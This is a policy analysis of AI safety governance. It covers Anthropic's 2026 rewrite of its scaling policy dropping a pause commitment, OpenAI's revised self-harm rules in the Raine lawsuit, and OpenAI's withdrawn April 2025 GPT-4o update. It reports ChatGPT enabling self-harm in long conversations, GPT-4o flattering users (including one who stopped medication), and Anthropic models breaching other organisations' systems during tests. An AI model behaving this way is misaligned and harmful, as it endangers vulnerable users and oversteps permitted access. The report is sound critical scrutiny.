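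The July 2026 revision affects the same conditions, because in version 3.4 a model is highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross it if the overall pace of AI progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of a runaway acceleration. This choice is coherent, but it means AI could already be doing a large share of the research without triggering either duty to delay.

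Anthropic disclosed the main change in the introduction to version 3.0, explaining that the previous policy had required acceptable risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same" and that the new one does not. The announcement post is vaguer, describing "more realistic unilateral commitments" and never using the word "pause".

The other changes in the rewrite were less visible. Of the 86 material changes Zhu counted, 58 were silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. Version 3.0 is also the only revision since May 2025 without a redline. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, though, and a list of dropped and weakened commitments would have helped more.

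### Why Anthropic dropped the rule

In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) credits the old policy with some successes but says its thresholds were much harder to measure than the company had expected. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run. The company could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

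Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models reached dangerous levels, but they mostly had not. Finally, it doubted that any single company could provide the safeguards required at higher levels. RAND describes its top security standard, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

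These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. Ambiguous tests are a reason for caution, and Anthropic says it had introduced the stronger safeguards whenever it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The fact that a safeguard is impossible also doesn't show that a company should go ahead without it, and in 2023 Anthropic said it would stop in that situation.

Anthropic's case therefore rests mostly on competition. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This might be right. But competition was already strong in 2023, and version 2 already had an exception for when a rival went first without safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has no duty to pause even if it is the first to reach a dangerous capability without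 adequate safeguards, provided that others are close behind. The company adds that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

### Did the old rule distort the tests?

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, summarises a different kind of argument from Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. He argues that this gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the risk.

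Events shortly before the rewrite make this plausible. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised earlier. The company was willing to do much of the work the threshold required, but still did not declare that the model had crossed it. The judgement may have been sincere, but an outsider cannot tell a sincere judgement from a convenient one when the evidence is this unclear and the judge has so much at stake.

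The activation of ASL-3 in May 2025 is evidence against this, because Anthropic introduced those safeguards while unsure whether it needed them. But it had already built them, at a cost it describes as reasonable. The pressure that Karnofsky describes should be strongest when the safeguards don't exist yet and the alternative is an indefinite pause, and Anthropic was approaching that situation when it changed the rule.

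If the argument is correct, retiring the rule should make Anthropic more candid about its measurements, because it is easier to admit a danger when the admission doesn't shut down the business. Some of the new requirements do encourage candour. In its Risk Reports, the company must state whether it believes it has crossed each threshold, and must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rival models are equally dangerous.

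But measuring risks candidly is of limited use if the company doesn't have to act on the results. Under the old rule, outsiders knew in advance what a bad result should lead to, so they could compare the result with the release. Under version 3.0, executives weigh the risks against the benefits case by case. If they release a model unchanged after an alarming result, they often haven't broken any written requirement. Dropping the constraint may therefore produce better measurements that are more likely to go unused.

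The incentive also remains, because Anthropic still decides whether to declare a model highly capable, and doing so may still lead to an outside review or a delay. The conflict of interest Karnofsky describes could also have been a reason to keep the consequence and have someone else do the measuring. Version 3.0 moves a little in this direction by requiring at least one outside reviewer to assess a Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and omits information important to judging the risk. The reviewer can publish disagreements but cannot block a release.

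### Was it ever a constraint?

Critics concluded, more harshly, that a commitment never constrained anything if its author drops it when it becomes hard to keep. On this view, the promise required nothing of Anthropic while its models were too weak to trigger it, and the company gave it up once there was a real chance that it would have to pause. Anthropic had meanwhile benefited from the promise, because people outside the company took it as a reason to worry less about its role in the AI race, and some of its employees encouraged them to.

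Anthropic's own list of what the old policy achieved includes safeguards but no pause. Anthropic says that it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to comply with ASL-3, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. A pause rule can make a company work harder on safeguards even if the company would have relaxed the rule rather than pause. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the rule constrained it for a while, at the levels where compliance was feasible. The critics' claim is stronger for the higher levels, where Anthropic never defined most of the safeguards and withdrew the rule before it had to apply them.

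Karnofsky responds to the charge of a broken promise by saying that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. He grants that people could easily have thought the policy was more binding. He is right about the text, but the right to change an unconditional promise doesn't make it conditional. Some critics agreed that the old rule was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, and to do so openly before breaking it. They still thought the company should lose some trust for having made the promise.

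Anthropic's new public targets are safer for it to announce than its old rule was. Version 3.0 introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the company describes as ambitious but achievable, not as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them through its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is real progress on a useful safeguard, but Anthropic chose a goal that it had "moderate confidence" of reaching and assessed the result itself. The old rule was supposed to apply even if the company turned out to be unable to meet it.

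### A second framework for the law

Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy California's SB 53 and similar laws. The first version dates from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic says it wants to keep the RSP focused on its most important measures and will use separate documents for legal requirements that exceed or differ from it. For example, the RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while SB 53 defines the term with specific thresholds, which Anthropic addresses in the compliance framework. The framework also repeats the law's thirty-day rule for justifying changes, in wording that Zhu found almost identical.

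If the fines under SB 53 apply only to the compliance document, Anthropic's remaining promises to delay may be purely voluntary, although the company says the RSP may also serve some regulatory requirements. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has shown it will write one document for the law and a different one "for real". An innocent explanation is that lawyers and safety researchers need different levels of precision. Still, a company with two frameworks can put its more ambitious promises in the one that nobody can enforce.

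### Pausing without a rule

Anthropic has paused some of its work since it dropped the commitment. In June 2026 it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In August it disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, after its models breached other organisations' systems during tests.

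In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States try to coordinate with China. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely.

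In the same essay he announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks, which moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time". Alignment means getting a model to act in line with human intentions. No incident had prompted the decision. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models to research their successors.

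This looks a lot like the 2023 rule in operation. Anthropic set a standard, found that it did not meet it, and waited. The delay is good evidence against the prediction that the company would never slow down voluntarily. It also weakens Anthropic's argument from competition, at least for short delays, because the company evidently thought it could wait six weeks without letting less careful developers take the lead. Investors don't seem to have minded. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day, though the rise may have had other causes.

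A binding rule, however, is meant for times when a company's leaders would rather continue, and in November Anthropic's leaders had already decided to wait. They also chose the standard and the length of the delay. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January, but it published no standard, so outsiders can't check whether it met its standard or relaxed it. In April the company had added to the RSP that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover. It was already free to pause in those cases, and the addition didn't require it to.

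Anthropic's roadmap of 19 October includes a plan for a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei has also asked for a law that would block companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Anthropic made essentially the same promise in 2023, but the law would also apply to its competitors, and Anthropic could not repeal it.

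## OpenAI's changed rules for conversations about self-harm

OpenAI's Model Spec covers narrower decisions than a safety framework does, such as what ChatGPT should do when a user writes that they want to die. OpenAI changed its rules for those conversations in May 2024 and again in February 2025. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, are suing the company. They argue that OpenAI removed protections both times in order to keep people talking. The published texts support only part of this argument.

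### The three texts

Before it wrote the Model Spec, OpenAI had a shorter set of guidelines, released as *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*. It used them in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers. According to Kopytoff's *‘I can’t answer that’* (2023), the guidelines date from July 2022, and OpenAI updated them that December and made them public in February 2023. Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint*, filed in their lawsuit in October 2025, reproduces the relevant passage. If a user requests inappropriate content, the assistant "should provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'". Such content includes anything that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm".

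OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) came out on 8 May 2024, five days before the company launched the model GPT-4o. It separates rules, which users and outside developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. One rule is that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The guidance on mental health is a default. The assistant should let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and it "should not change or quit the conversation".

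In the version of 12 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave each instruction a level of authority. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is at the highest level, "Platform", which nobody outside OpenAI can override. The mental-health guidance is at the lower "User" level. It says the assistant "should never" quit the conversation, where the earlier version said "should not". OpenAI also added a section on disallowed content, which includes sexual content involving minors and instructions for weapons, but put the self-harm ban elsewhere, under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations".

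| | 2022 guidelines | May 2024 Model Spec | February 2025 Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm content | Refuse if it "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | Must not "encourage or enable" self-harm | Must not "encourage or enable" self-harm |
| User in distress | No instruction in the passage on inappropriate content | Listen, offer resources, "should not" quit | Listen, offer resources, "should never" quit |
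| Self-harm on a list of disallowed content | Yes | No such list | No |
| Use in training, according to OpenAI | Used in fine-tuning | "Not yet used" in this form | Models "do not yet fully reflect" it |

### What the Raines allege and how OpenAI answered

The Raines first sued OpenAI in August 2025. In October, they amended the suit to allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, which could raise the damages, according to *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025). Their lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

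The Raines allege that OpenAI came to see refusals as an interruption that weakened users' attachment to ChatGPT and shortened their time on it. Their evidence for this motive is mainly the timing of the changes and the design of GPT-4o, which they say favoured replies that prolonged a conversation. When OpenAI announced the February revision, it gave different reasons, writing that it wanted to support customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom while keeping guardrails against real harm. A company can leave a commercial motive out of an announcement, but proving one would probably take internal documents.

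OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but said ChatGPT had not caused it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. The Wikipedia article *Raine v. OpenAI* says the company also argued that he had sought advice elsewhere and had misled ChatGPT about why he was asking.

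These replies are mostly about what caused the death. They don't settle whether OpenAI weakened its rules, and the company did not respond when Ostrovsky's magazine, TIME, asked for comment on the amended complaint. The Raines have asked for a jury trial, but no jury had heard either side's account when OpenAI filed its answer.

### Did OpenAI retire a constraint?

The Raines interpret the 2022 guidelines as an order to refuse "any discussion of suicide or self-harm". The passage they reproduce covers only requests for content. A teenager who writes that he feels like dying has not asked for anything that promotes self-harm, and the passage contains no instruction for answering him. OpenAI may still have trained ChatGPT to refuse in such cases, as the Raines say it did. ChatGPT conversations from 2022 and 2023 would show whether they are right.

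In May 2024 OpenAI loosened the ban by dropping "depicts", which could have covered a scene in a novel, and tightened it by adding "enable", which covers practical help even without encouragement. Under Zhu's rule for mixed changes, this would count as a weakening. But practical help is probably more dangerous than a fictional scene for somebody at risk, so the new scope seems better. The removal of the prescribed refusal is a bigger loss, because checking for the words "I can't answer that" is easier than judging whether a model "enabled" something.

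The Raines' account of the February revision is less accurate. They allege that OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content, but the May 2024 text had no such list. Ostrovsky more accurately describes the change as a new list that omitted self-harm. The plaintiffs' press sheet, *News Alert* (2025), goes further than the complaint and wrongly claims that OpenAI "downgraded" the ban to taking care and trying to prevent imminent harm. The duty to prevent imminent harm is a separate instruction, and the ban appears in the same section at Platform level. The Raines quote the ban in their complaint, although they argue that OpenAI knew it was ineffective.

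They also contrast the warning to "take extra care" over suicide with the outright refusal of requests for copyrighted material. Both are formally Platform rules, but a person writing training examples might have treated "take extra care" as a softer instruction than "do not generate", so the heading was a poor choice.

Leaving self-harm off the list also closed a loophole. In the 2024 version, OpenAI told the assistant never to refuse to translate, summarise or otherwise transform text a user supplied, and this exception overrode the rules above it, including the one on self-harm. In the February version, OpenAI limited the exception to the kinds of content on the list, so it no longer applied to self-harm. The list also includes a ban on detailed steps for activities that "could harm people", which would seem to cover self-harm anyway.

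The February revision moved the ban without weakening it, which this report does not count as retiring a rule. The May 2024 revision did retire the flat refusal of anything that depicts self-harm. The instruction to stay in the conversation probably matters more, but it replaced a constraint only if ChatGPT had previously been refusing to talk to people in distress.

### Refusing a request and staying in the conversation

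ChatGPT had to keep the conversation going but not enable self-harm, and it could do both. In a worked example from the February text, a user asks for information about ending their life. In the approved answer, ChatGPT declines, expresses concern, gives a crisis line and offers to keep listening. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told Ostrovsky that the two instructions contradict each other. If they did, the ban on enabling self-harm would take priority because it has the higher authority.

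The Raines describe a second contradiction, which they blame on the rush to launch GPT-4o. They say ChatGPT had to assume the best about users' intentions and could not ask them to clarify. In May 2024, however, OpenAI told the assistant to ask clarifying questions when a request was markedly unclear. The February 2025 text does forbid asking about intent to decide whether to refuse, but that rule is in the section on illicit behaviour. The assumption of good intent applies only where nothing else rules out an answer.

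A better objection to the instruction to stay is that it keeps vulnerable users in long conversations, where the ban works least well. On the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, acknowledging that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its rules.

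A flat refusal may be no better for somebody in crisis. Refusing to give information about self-harm methods makes sense, and neither side in the lawsuit defends providing it. The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025) notes that suicidal episodes are often brief, and that keeping the means of self-harm out of reach during one can save a life. The disagreement is about the rest of the conversation. Crisis lines generally train volunteers to listen without judging and to avoid ending a call abruptly. OpenAI's 2024 guidance is much closer to this approach than "I can't answer that", which a person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts could easily take as rejection.

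A chatbot is a poor substitute for a volunteer, though, because a volunteer can judge how serious the danger is and involve other people, and the call eventually ends. ChatGPT is available for hours every day, and under the Model Spec it could do little more than recommend help. A group of clinicians recommended in an open letter of September 2025, which the Raines cite, that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it is not human and cannot provide the support the person needs. They said it should then direct the person to someone they trust and to a crisis line.

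The clinicians' proposal differs from both of OpenAI's approaches. The 2022 refusal, as quoted, did not direct the user to anyone, while the later guidance includes crisis resources but does not specify when the model should step back. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the family's original lawsuit called for ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm. This could fit the clinicians' advice if the last message put the user in touch with a person, but otherwise it would repeat the main fault of the 2022 refusal.

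OpenAI's new guidance was more humane in tone than the refusal it replaced, and closer to how people are taught to respond to someone who talks about self-harm. But advice against hanging up on somebody doesn't justify a rule that a machine should *never* end or redirect a conversation.

### Did ChatGPT change when the text did?

The instruction to stay in the conversation may have begun to affect ChatGPT's behaviour before OpenAI published it, or only some time afterwards. In May 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet used the Model Spec in its current form, though parts came from documents it had already used in training. GPT-4o launched five days later, so OpenAI is unlikely to have trained it on that exact text.

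The February version raises the same problem. OpenAI told the assistant to follow the version of the Model Spec it was trained on and ignore later ones, so publishing a new version on 12 February could not by itself change how ChatGPT behaved that day. OpenAI would have had to retrain the model or change the hidden instructions and filters around it, which it could have done on another date.

There is some evidence that OpenAI changed the running system at about that time. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* reports that OpenAI eased ChatGPT's moderation safeguards in February 2025. Moderation is separate software that checks what passes between the user and the model. If the easing extended to self-harm, it could have mattered more than anything in the Model Spec. That would support the family's claim about timing but undermine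 their explanation, which depends on the Model Spec's wording.

The family also point to Adam's use of ChatGPT. According to the *News Alert*, he had a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, and 1.6% of them contained self-harm language. By March he had 200 chats a day, 11% of them with such language, and by April 300 a day and 17%. The complaint uses inconsistent units. The Raines allege more than 300 chats a day by April in one place, more than 300 messages in a single day in another, and eventually more than 650 messages a day elsewhere. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

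These figures cannot show that the revision caused the increase. None of them are for February, so the rise could have begun before the new text, after it, or in March. They also describe one person whose condition was getting worse. A deepening crisis could lead somebody to use ChatGPT more, and heavier use could deepen the crisis, so the effect may well have run in both directions. (A notoriously flattering update to GPT-4o came out only later in April, too late to explain any of this.)

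A better test would compare weekly figures from before and after the change for many users, including some whose version of ChatGPT stayed the same. OpenAI may have the data for this, and the lawsuit could force the company to hand over some of it.

### Tests of single replies

The Raines also allege that OpenAI tested GPT-4o badly. They say OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch forward to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google event by a day, which compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. According to the complaint, he personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The complaint quotes an employee as saying the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe.

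If true, these allegations reflect badly on OpenAI, but some have little to do with self-harm. The complaint also quotes an admission, which it attributes to OpenAI's preparedness team, that testing was "squeezed". That team evaluates catastrophic risks, and self-harm was not among the four categories in its framework at the time, so more time for its tests would not necessarily have revealed how GPT-4o responds to a suicidal teenager.

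The Raines also allege that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single messages, although it had designed the model for long conversations. They infer this from the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which includes results for GPT-4o. By their reading, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers sent one harmful message and recorded one reply, but 73.5%, or roughly one failure in four, when testers used conversations of several turns.

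OpenAI published the lower score fifteen months after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and nothing in the complaint shows that it had a similar result at launch. On these facts, OpenAI did not fail to use a measurement it already had. A company that never tests long conversations has failed to measure a harm, which is a different failure but may be just as serious.

The February revision could be different, because the Raines allege that OpenAI's internal data already showed a sharp rise in conversations involving mental-health crises. They make this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that plaintiffs believe but cannot yet prove directly. If documents confirm it and OpenAI loosened the system without responding to the data, then OpenAI had a measurement and did not use it.

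The evidence fits an unimplemented prohibition better than either of the other failures. Throughout the months in question, the Model Spec banned enabling self-harm. If the Raines' figures are correct, GPT-4o nearly always followed the ban in a single exchange but often broke it over several turns.

People in distress often hide why they are asking a question, so this is a foreseeable part of ordinary use. OpenAI could object that Adam misled ChatGPT, since this report's criteria exclude safeguards that a determined attacker defeats. But OpenAI's explanation is that the safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, which can happen even if the user is honest. How the testers wrote their conversations would still matter, because a score from deliberate attempts to break the model would be weaker evidence of how it handles plain requests.

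### Later revisions

OpenAI published further versions of the Model Spec in 2025, including those of 11 April and 27 October. In February it had written that some harmful requests call for "refusal or extra caution". By October it had changed this to "refusal or safe completion", where safe completion means giving as much of an answer as is safe. On 18 December it announced principles for users under 18 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). OpenAI said these principles strengthened guardrails and clarified how models should behave in higher-risk situations.

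OpenAI also described changes to the system itself in its August 2025 post. It wrote that it trains ChatGPT not to comply when somebody wants to hurt themselves, but to acknowledge their feelings and steer them toward help. It also said that filters automatically block answers that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors, and that ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. The Raines sued OpenAI, and they call the measures it announced afterward cosmetic because the company has not restored the old refusal.

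OpenAI also says it worked with mental health experts to update its policies and training so that ChatGPT recognises warning signs that build up over a long conversation. If a user makes an ambiguous request after showing signs of distress, ChatGPT should then refuse, calm the situation and guide the user toward support. The Raines had alleged that ChatGPT ignored such signs and assumed innocent intent each time.

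Restoring the 2022 rule might not have fixed this weakness, because a model that stops following "do not enable self-harm" after hundreds of messages could also stop following "do not discuss it". The automatic cut-off the family asked for would be more dependable if OpenAI enforced it with separate software instead of relying on the model's training.

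## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT so eager to please that the company withdrew it within days. Some expert testers had been uneasy about the update before the launch, but OpenAI trusted its good test scores and the satisfied trial users. A week after the launch, the company published much of what it had known beforehand. The Raines' lawyers may need court orders to establish what OpenAI knew before it first released the model.

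### Release and withdrawal

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear, for example by praising a bad business plan or abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees. OpenAI's Model Spec already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". OpenAI wrote that the assistant should be a firm sounding board for people's ideas and not "a sponge that doles out praise" (quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, 2025).

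According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they limited the damage by changing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation. On Monday they started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

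Users had complained at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times, report that ChatGPT told somebody who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law describes a more dangerous exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. These are individual reports, and neither OpenAI account includes an estimate of how common such replies were. But OpenAI acknowledged that the model had fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

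### How users' approval entered the training

OpenAI makes an update like this one by training an existing model further, first on examples of good answers and then through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, OpenAI's system rates them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

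A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so using this feedback in training was sensible. But people tend to like agreement, and adding a new signal dilutes the others. In an invented example, the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal makes up 90% of the rating, the frank answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to favour flattery even though both signals still give the answers the same scores.

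In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update included fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because the company did not publish the weights it gave to its reward signals. Aidan McLaughlin, one of OpenAI's model designers, separately blamed the system message that the update launched with.

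### The evidence before launch

OpenAI had four kinds of evidence about the update.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result | Could it reveal sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good | No, because none of them scored it |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harmful requests from malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed | Only by accident |
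| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Good | No, because flattery can improve all three |
| Expert testers | Impressions of staff who had spent a long time with the model | Some felt it was "slightly off" | Yes, if somebody asked what was off |

The offline evaluations failed to detect the flattery because they did not measure it. A model can praise a terrible poem and still solve equations, so the flattery would not lower its score.

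The A/B tests had a worse problem. In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. OpenAI had just trained the model to write answers that people liked, and the test then measured whether people liked them. The result would have been good whether the model had become more helpful or merely more flattering. A 2023 Anthropic study cited by Georgetown Law used 266 common misconceptions and found that models trained to predict human preferences often favoured a well-written answer that confirmed the misconception over an accurate one. OpenAI also conceded in its shorter account that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A brief trial records whether users like a flattering answer, but misses the harm if it misleads them over the following months.

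No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on mirroring, in which a model echoes the user, and on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Georgetown Law points to two public datasets that OpenAI could have used.

### A vague warning against good numbers

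OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The decision to release the update was less foolish than it now looks. Only some of the testers were uneasy, and by OpenAI's account some of them were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. People who work closely with a product may dislike a change that its users welcome, and a company would release very little if it withheld every update that felt odd to someone.

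OpenAI treated the users' approval as a reason to discount the testers' unease, but it was a poor reason. The A/B results would have looked good whether or not the model was flattering users, so they were little evidence that the testers were wrong. Before deciding whether to launch, OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples, graded a few hundred replies for flattery, or run the trial for longer. Its accounts do not mention whether anyone suggested these steps.

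In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. As part of the background to the launch, Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report from the same month that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it differently, because running the same tests for another month would have produced the same good scores.

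### The internal discussion

The New York Times investigation, published in November 2025, makes the warning look much less vague. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and some anonymously.

OpenAI tested a handful of the best of many candidate versions on users. One version, known internally as HH, won partly because its users were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, according to four employees. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and felt that it was off, according to a member of the team. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and its validation of users over-the-top. Three employees said the team had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy.

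OpenAI mentions neither the Slack channel nor the figures on users returning daily in its two accounts, though the longer one lists "usage patterns" among the things A/B tests measure. The company also wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. The article and OpenAI's accounts could both be true if OpenAI did not count a Slack discussion as part of the testing, or if the team opened the channel after the launch. The article places the channel before the decision but gives no date. OpenAI does admit that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

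OpenAI also had reasons to be wary of the daily-return figures. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more, but it means that a rise in use is not clearly a good sign. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, confirmed this and said the emails had put the behaviour "on our radar".

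### An unused measurement and a missing test

Sycophancy itself was largely unmeasured. Nobody at OpenAI had scored the update for it before release, so there was no score to ignore.

OpenAI had the testers' impressions before launch and discussed whether to act on them, but nothing in its accounts suggests that it delayed, limited or altered the release as a result. The only doubt is whether the impressions were specific enough to count as a measurement of this harm. "Slightly off" barely qualifies, although OpenAI later decided that the testers had been picking up on something its other tests missed. If the Times's sources are right, the testers had identified the problem itself, and their impressions clearly count.

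On balance, the evidence suggests that OpenAI had a measurement of the problem and did not use it. The lack of a test for sycophancy helps explain why OpenAI dismissed the warning so easily. Its statement that "we didn't catch this before launch" is accurate about the automated tests but understates the responsibility of the people who made the decision. "Don't be sycophantic" is a target rather than a flat ban, so the release was not a case of an unimplemented prohibition.

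Withdrawing the update only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which it described as more balanced. But Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. They report that OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lacked GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI used what it had learned to adjust GG's system prompt, though it has since acknowledged that a system prompt affects a model's answers less than further training does.

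### Can a tester now stop a launch?

Before April 2025, OpenAI had mostly used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception to track progress, not to block releases. In the May account, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a release. It also committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned, in some cases, to let volunteers try models early.

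Under this commitment, OpenAI should not have released the April update as it did. But it did not specify who decides when testers disagree, or how serious their concerns must be. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gave the first published scores. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paying ones. OpenAI had clearly begun to measure the problem and act on the results, but the card's sycophancy section does not include a score that would have stopped the release.

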